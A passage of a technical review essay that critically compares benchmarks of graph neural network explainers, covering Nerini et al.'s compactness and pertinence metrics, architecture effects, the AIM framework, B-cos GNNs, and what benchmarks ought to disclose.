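Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on ten tasks without using known answers. They used five graphs, each with one task about nodes and one about links. The tasks are classification on the citation network Cora, a network of GitHub developers, and BA-Shapes. They are regression, where the GNN predicts a number, on a graph linking films that share viewers and a random graph with generated labels. For each task, they trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GAT, and every explainer explained the same 100 targets.

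Besides running time, they used three metrics, each computed separately for features and edges:

- Effective Compactness is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, starting with whatever the explainer ranked highest and stopping at 100. Lower is better. For edges, a change is a deletion. For features, it replaces a value with one taken from a typical target that has a different prediction.
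- Pertinence is the share of these steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output further than a random order has, averaged over many random orders.
- Stability is the similarity between repeated explanations of the same input.

In the 20-edge example, the prediction changes only when m4 is removed, after m1, m2, m3 and b1, so Effective Compactness is 5. Ranking the four motif edges first would reduce it to 4. If the confidence depends only on how many motif edges are left, Pertinence is 0.95 for the flawed ranking and 0.94 for the better one. Both rankings score lowest at the first step, because one random order in five also starts with a motif edge and ties count as losses. The better ranking has fewer later steps to offset that low score. Pertinence can therefore separate a good ranking from a random one, but it is a poor way to choose between two good ones.

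These are the averages for node classification. (Deconvolution and Guided Backprop are variants of saliency that suppress negative gradients, LRP is a decomposition method, and GraphMask learns which messages the GNN can do without.)

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Compactness, features | Compactness, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
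| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Input×Gradient also did well on the other tasks, with a pertinence of 0.78 to 0.90 for features and 0.83 to 1.00 for edges. It took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation. Integrated Gradients scored about the same but usually took 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. Nerini and colleagues therefore recommend Input×Gradient as the default.

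Plain saliency did much worse, although it starts from the same gradients. Part of the gap may come from the data. Cora has 1,433 word features per article, nearly all of them zero, and Input×Gradient gives every absent word a score of zero. Most steps in a random order replace one zero with another, which changes nothing. A useful control would be a rule that ranks the words that are present first, in random order, since it might get much of the same pertinence. For edges, the sign probably matters. If every edge has a weight of 1, Input×Gradient is the signed gradient, whereas saliency normally uses the gradient's absolute size. Saliency therefore also gives high ranks to edges that count against the prediction, and deleting those raises the model's output.

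The paper's guidelines say to reject explanations with a pertinence below 0.5, which they equate with random. But a random explainer scores only 0.35 if 30% of the steps are ties, so GraphMask's 0.31 for edges in link classification may be little worse than chance. The guidelines also describe a stability of 0 as completely random, but two masks of random scores between 0 and 1 would have a stability of about 0.65 on a large graph. The recommended minimum of 0.80 is therefore less demanding than it looks.

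The choice of explainers limits the result most. Each one had to handle classification and regression on both nodes and links, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These criteria excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, among others, and the authors acknowledge the selection bias. The criteria make sense for a company that wants one tool for all these uses. But the ranking offers little guidance to a chemist with a molecule classifier, because none of the ten tasks is graph classification. The chemist also has no reason to rule out SubgraphX because it can't explain link regression.

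### Changing the architecture

Longa and colleagues had already shown that results depend on the GNN. They tested ten explainers on eight architectures and six datasets, four for graph classification and two for node classification. They measured plausibility as ROC AUC against the planted answer. For fidelity, they combined necessity and sufficiency in graph classification, but used only sufficiency in node classification.

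In graph classification, GIN was the hardest architecture to explain by both measures on three of the four datasets. In node classification, GIN had the best fidelity, while GraphSAGE had the most plausible explanations but the worst fidelity. The study could not explain these differences.

Their overall rankings also hide a lot of variation, because they include only the best-explained class for each combination of dataset, model and explainer. On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer applied to a GCN had a plausibility of about 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.7 to 0.8 for nodes at the base and top of the house, but both were around 0.5 for nodes in the middle. For a user who needs explanations for every class, the worst class's scores would be more informative than the best class's.

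Proszewska and Siddharth provide a more direct comparison. Their AIM framework has ten scores, covering agreement with known answers, the quality of individual explanations, and the quality of the general patterns that some models learn. Before applying the full set, they looked for the best explainer for each model. The table shows the overlap between the marked nodes and the known answer for two of the explainers. (ProtGNN compares graphs with learned prototypes. KerGNN and XGKN, the authors' own model, compare neighbourhoods with small learned graphs.)

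| Model | BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer | BA-2Motifs, Integrated Gradients | MUTAG, GNNExplainer | MUTAG, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GAT | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ProtGNN | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| KerGNN | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| XGKN | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

On BA-2Motifs, Integrated Gradients performs better than the other explainer for four models and worse for XGKN. For ProtGNN, it performs better on BA-2Motifs and worse on MUTAG. Either explainer could therefore have ranked first in a benchmark with one model and one dataset.

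AIM is mainly meant for comparing explanations across models. Proszewska and Siddharth argue that changes in raw output are unreliable for this because models differ in their scales and decision boundaries, so they check only whether the predicted class changes. This removes the effect of scale, but the result still depends on the model's confidence. With two classes, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a change and a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't, so a less confident model can appear to have more necessary explanations. They also give each model its own explainer, so each score describes a model and explainer together. GIN with Integrated Gradients matched the known answers on BA-2Motifs better than GAT did (0.51 against 0.26), even though GAT has an attention mechanism that supposedly makes it easier to interpret.

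The choice of threshold also favors the explainers. For each experiment they tried nine thresholds and kept the one that agreed best with the known answer, which a user with real data can't do. Their figures suggest that moving the threshold one step can make a statistically significant difference, although they report that it doesn't. XGKN's overlap on BA-2Motifs falls from 0.50 to 0.38 at the next threshold up, and a t-test on the reported means and standard deviations over ten splits gives a p-value of about 0.007.

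### Models that supply their own contributions

Another way to get better scores is to change the model. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the usual layers inside a GIN with units whose output depends on how well the input lines up with the unit's weights:

$$f_j(x) = \lVert x \rVert \; |\cos(x, w_j)|^{B} \; \mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x, w_j)\big)$$

Here $w_j$ has length 1, and a larger $B$ requires closer alignment. The output of such a unit equals $W(x)\,x$, the input multiplied by weights that depend on it. If the GNN combines its messages only by summing, the whole network has this form. Each feature's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

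Groß and colleagues compared these contributions with GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and the self-explaining model GSAT. They applied the first two methods to an ordinary GIN. They marked as many nodes as the known answer contains and computed the Jaccard index between the marked nodes and the answer. In the second dataset, the GNN must identify which halogen atoms are attached to a benzene ring and in what positions.

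| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | GSAT | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Halogens on benzene | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

An explanation took about a millisecond, compared with 60 to 80 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients and around 300 for GNNExplainer. However, predictive performance fell on two datasets of real molecules. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.80 to 0.72 on one and from 0.79 to 0.73 on the other. On the digits it rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

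Only the first two columns of the table describe the same model, so the table does not show that B-cos contributions are a better explainer. The B-cos model may rely more on the marked nodes. Applying GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients to the B-cos model would separate the effect of the explainer from that of the model.

The paper describes the contributions as faithful by construction. They do sum to the output, but they don't show how the output changes when an input is removed. Take one unit with $B = 2$, equal weights, and two inputs that both equal 1. The output is 1.41, and each input contributes 0.71. Setting one input to zero lowers the output by 0.91, to 0.50, because the effective weights change with the input. A removal test can therefore disagree with an exact decomposition. The contributions also cover only nodes and their features, not edges.

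### Which causes have evidence behind them

To show that a factor causes rankings to conflict, an experiment has to change that factor and hold the rest fixed. Such a comparison shows that the choice of score causes conflicts. On the same predictions by the same models, GNNExplainer scores far higher than Deconvolution on features (0.90 against 0.58) and far lower on edges (0.54 against 0.84). The AIM results show in the same way that the model and the dataset also cause conflicts.

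The reasons for these effects are less certain, but He and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that if an edge's gradient stays positive at every mask value from 0 to 1, GNNExplainer's objective, without its penalties, is optimized by keeping the edge completely, and if the gradient stays negative, by dropping it, regardless of the gradient's size. In a simple one-layer GNN, GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to those from a rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient (a cosine similarity of 0.998). In a four-layer GNN, the similarity was 0.85. An explainer that treats all helpful edges alike can't rank the most helpful first, which would hurt it in any test that removes edges in order. He and colleagues say only that this may explain why plain gradients sometimes beat GNNExplainer.

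How the task affects explainer rankings is mostly conjecture. Longa et al. suggest that gradient methods suit node classification because the gradient covers only the node's neighbourhood, but their node and graph experiments also use different datasets and fidelity formulas. He et al. found that few edge gradients change sign between mask values of 0 and 1 in node classification, while almost all do in graph classification, but nobody has yet shown that this difference changes a ranking.

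Two explainers can also look interchangeable on some models but not on others. Matuszek and colleagues tested nine of their hand-set GNNs under two conditions, labelled r1 and r2. Input×Gradient scored at least 0.94 on every model under r1 and exactly 0.50 under r2, as did saliency. Integrated Gradients scored at least 0.99 under r2. This pattern would fit an output that has levelled off, where averaging the gradient helps. On such models, Integrated Gradients would be worth the extra second it takes.

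Luo and colleagues found that the gaps between explainers narrow as more edges are kept, because a large enough explanation includes the right edges however the explainer ranks them. Di Mauro and colleagues showed that explainers usually score higher when the evaluator removes edges the same way they do. Comparisons between papers can rarely isolate either effect. On BA-2Motifs with a GIN, Integrated Gradients has twice GNNExplainer's overlap in the AIM results but slightly less than GNNExplainer in the B-cos results. The two papers cut explanations differently, but they also use different trained models and copies of the dataset.

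If a benchmark averages ranks, adding or removing explainers can reorder the others even when their scores stay the same. Suppose explainer A beats B on two datasets and loses on a third, giving average ranks of 1.33 and 1.67. If two more explainers come last on the first two datasets but land between B and A on the third, A's average becomes 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead. Averages over families of explainers also depend on which explainers are included. In Longa and colleagues' graph classification results, the best individual explainers used gradients, yet the two perturbation explainers ranked higher on average than the seven gradient explainers.

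The poor results of gradient methods after retraining still need explaining. Integrated Gradients had an edge pertinence of 0.87 in node classification, so its top edges matter to the trained model. If the rest of the graph contains substitute evidence, a retrained model could do without those edges, which would explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than random edges in *GInX-Eval*. This is plausible but untested, since neither paper ran both tests on the same GNNs. The papers also used different tasks, with node and link tasks in one and graph classification in the other.

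### What a benchmark has to disclose

A ranking transfers to a new case only if the reader can tell whether the new case differs in something that affects the order. A benchmark should therefore report:

- the task, the architecture with its depth and readout, and the accuracy of each model;
- the kind of features, including how many are usually zero;
- whether the score concerns nodes, edges or features, and any conversion between them;
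- the exact formula, including how it treats ties;
- how it chose the explanation size, and whether it used the known answer to do so;
- how it removed edges or replaced features, and which explainers use the same operation internally;
- the score of a random explainer under the same procedure;
- separate results for each model, dataset and class, with the spread over training seeds;
- the explainers it excluded, with the reason for each.

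The list should include the model's accuracy, even when the metric ignores the true labels. In Nerini and colleagues' benchmark, the models for GitHub links were only 60% to 62% accurate. As they rightly point out, an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. But if such a model is also unsure of its predictions, a few deletions in any order may change them, and a low Effective Compactness would then be weak evidence about the explainer.

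The code would settle most of the remaining questions, but the benchmark's library is proprietary and only selected snippets are available on request. The paper gives sensible advice on applying its results to new data. Stability and running time should carry over, but users should measure pertinence and compactness again, on 50 to 100 cases at first and at least 200 before relying on an explainer in production. Someone with a GIN that classifies molecules could start by running Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX on it at the same explanation size. Even a small test on that GIN is better evidence for choosing an explainer than a large benchmark on other models.
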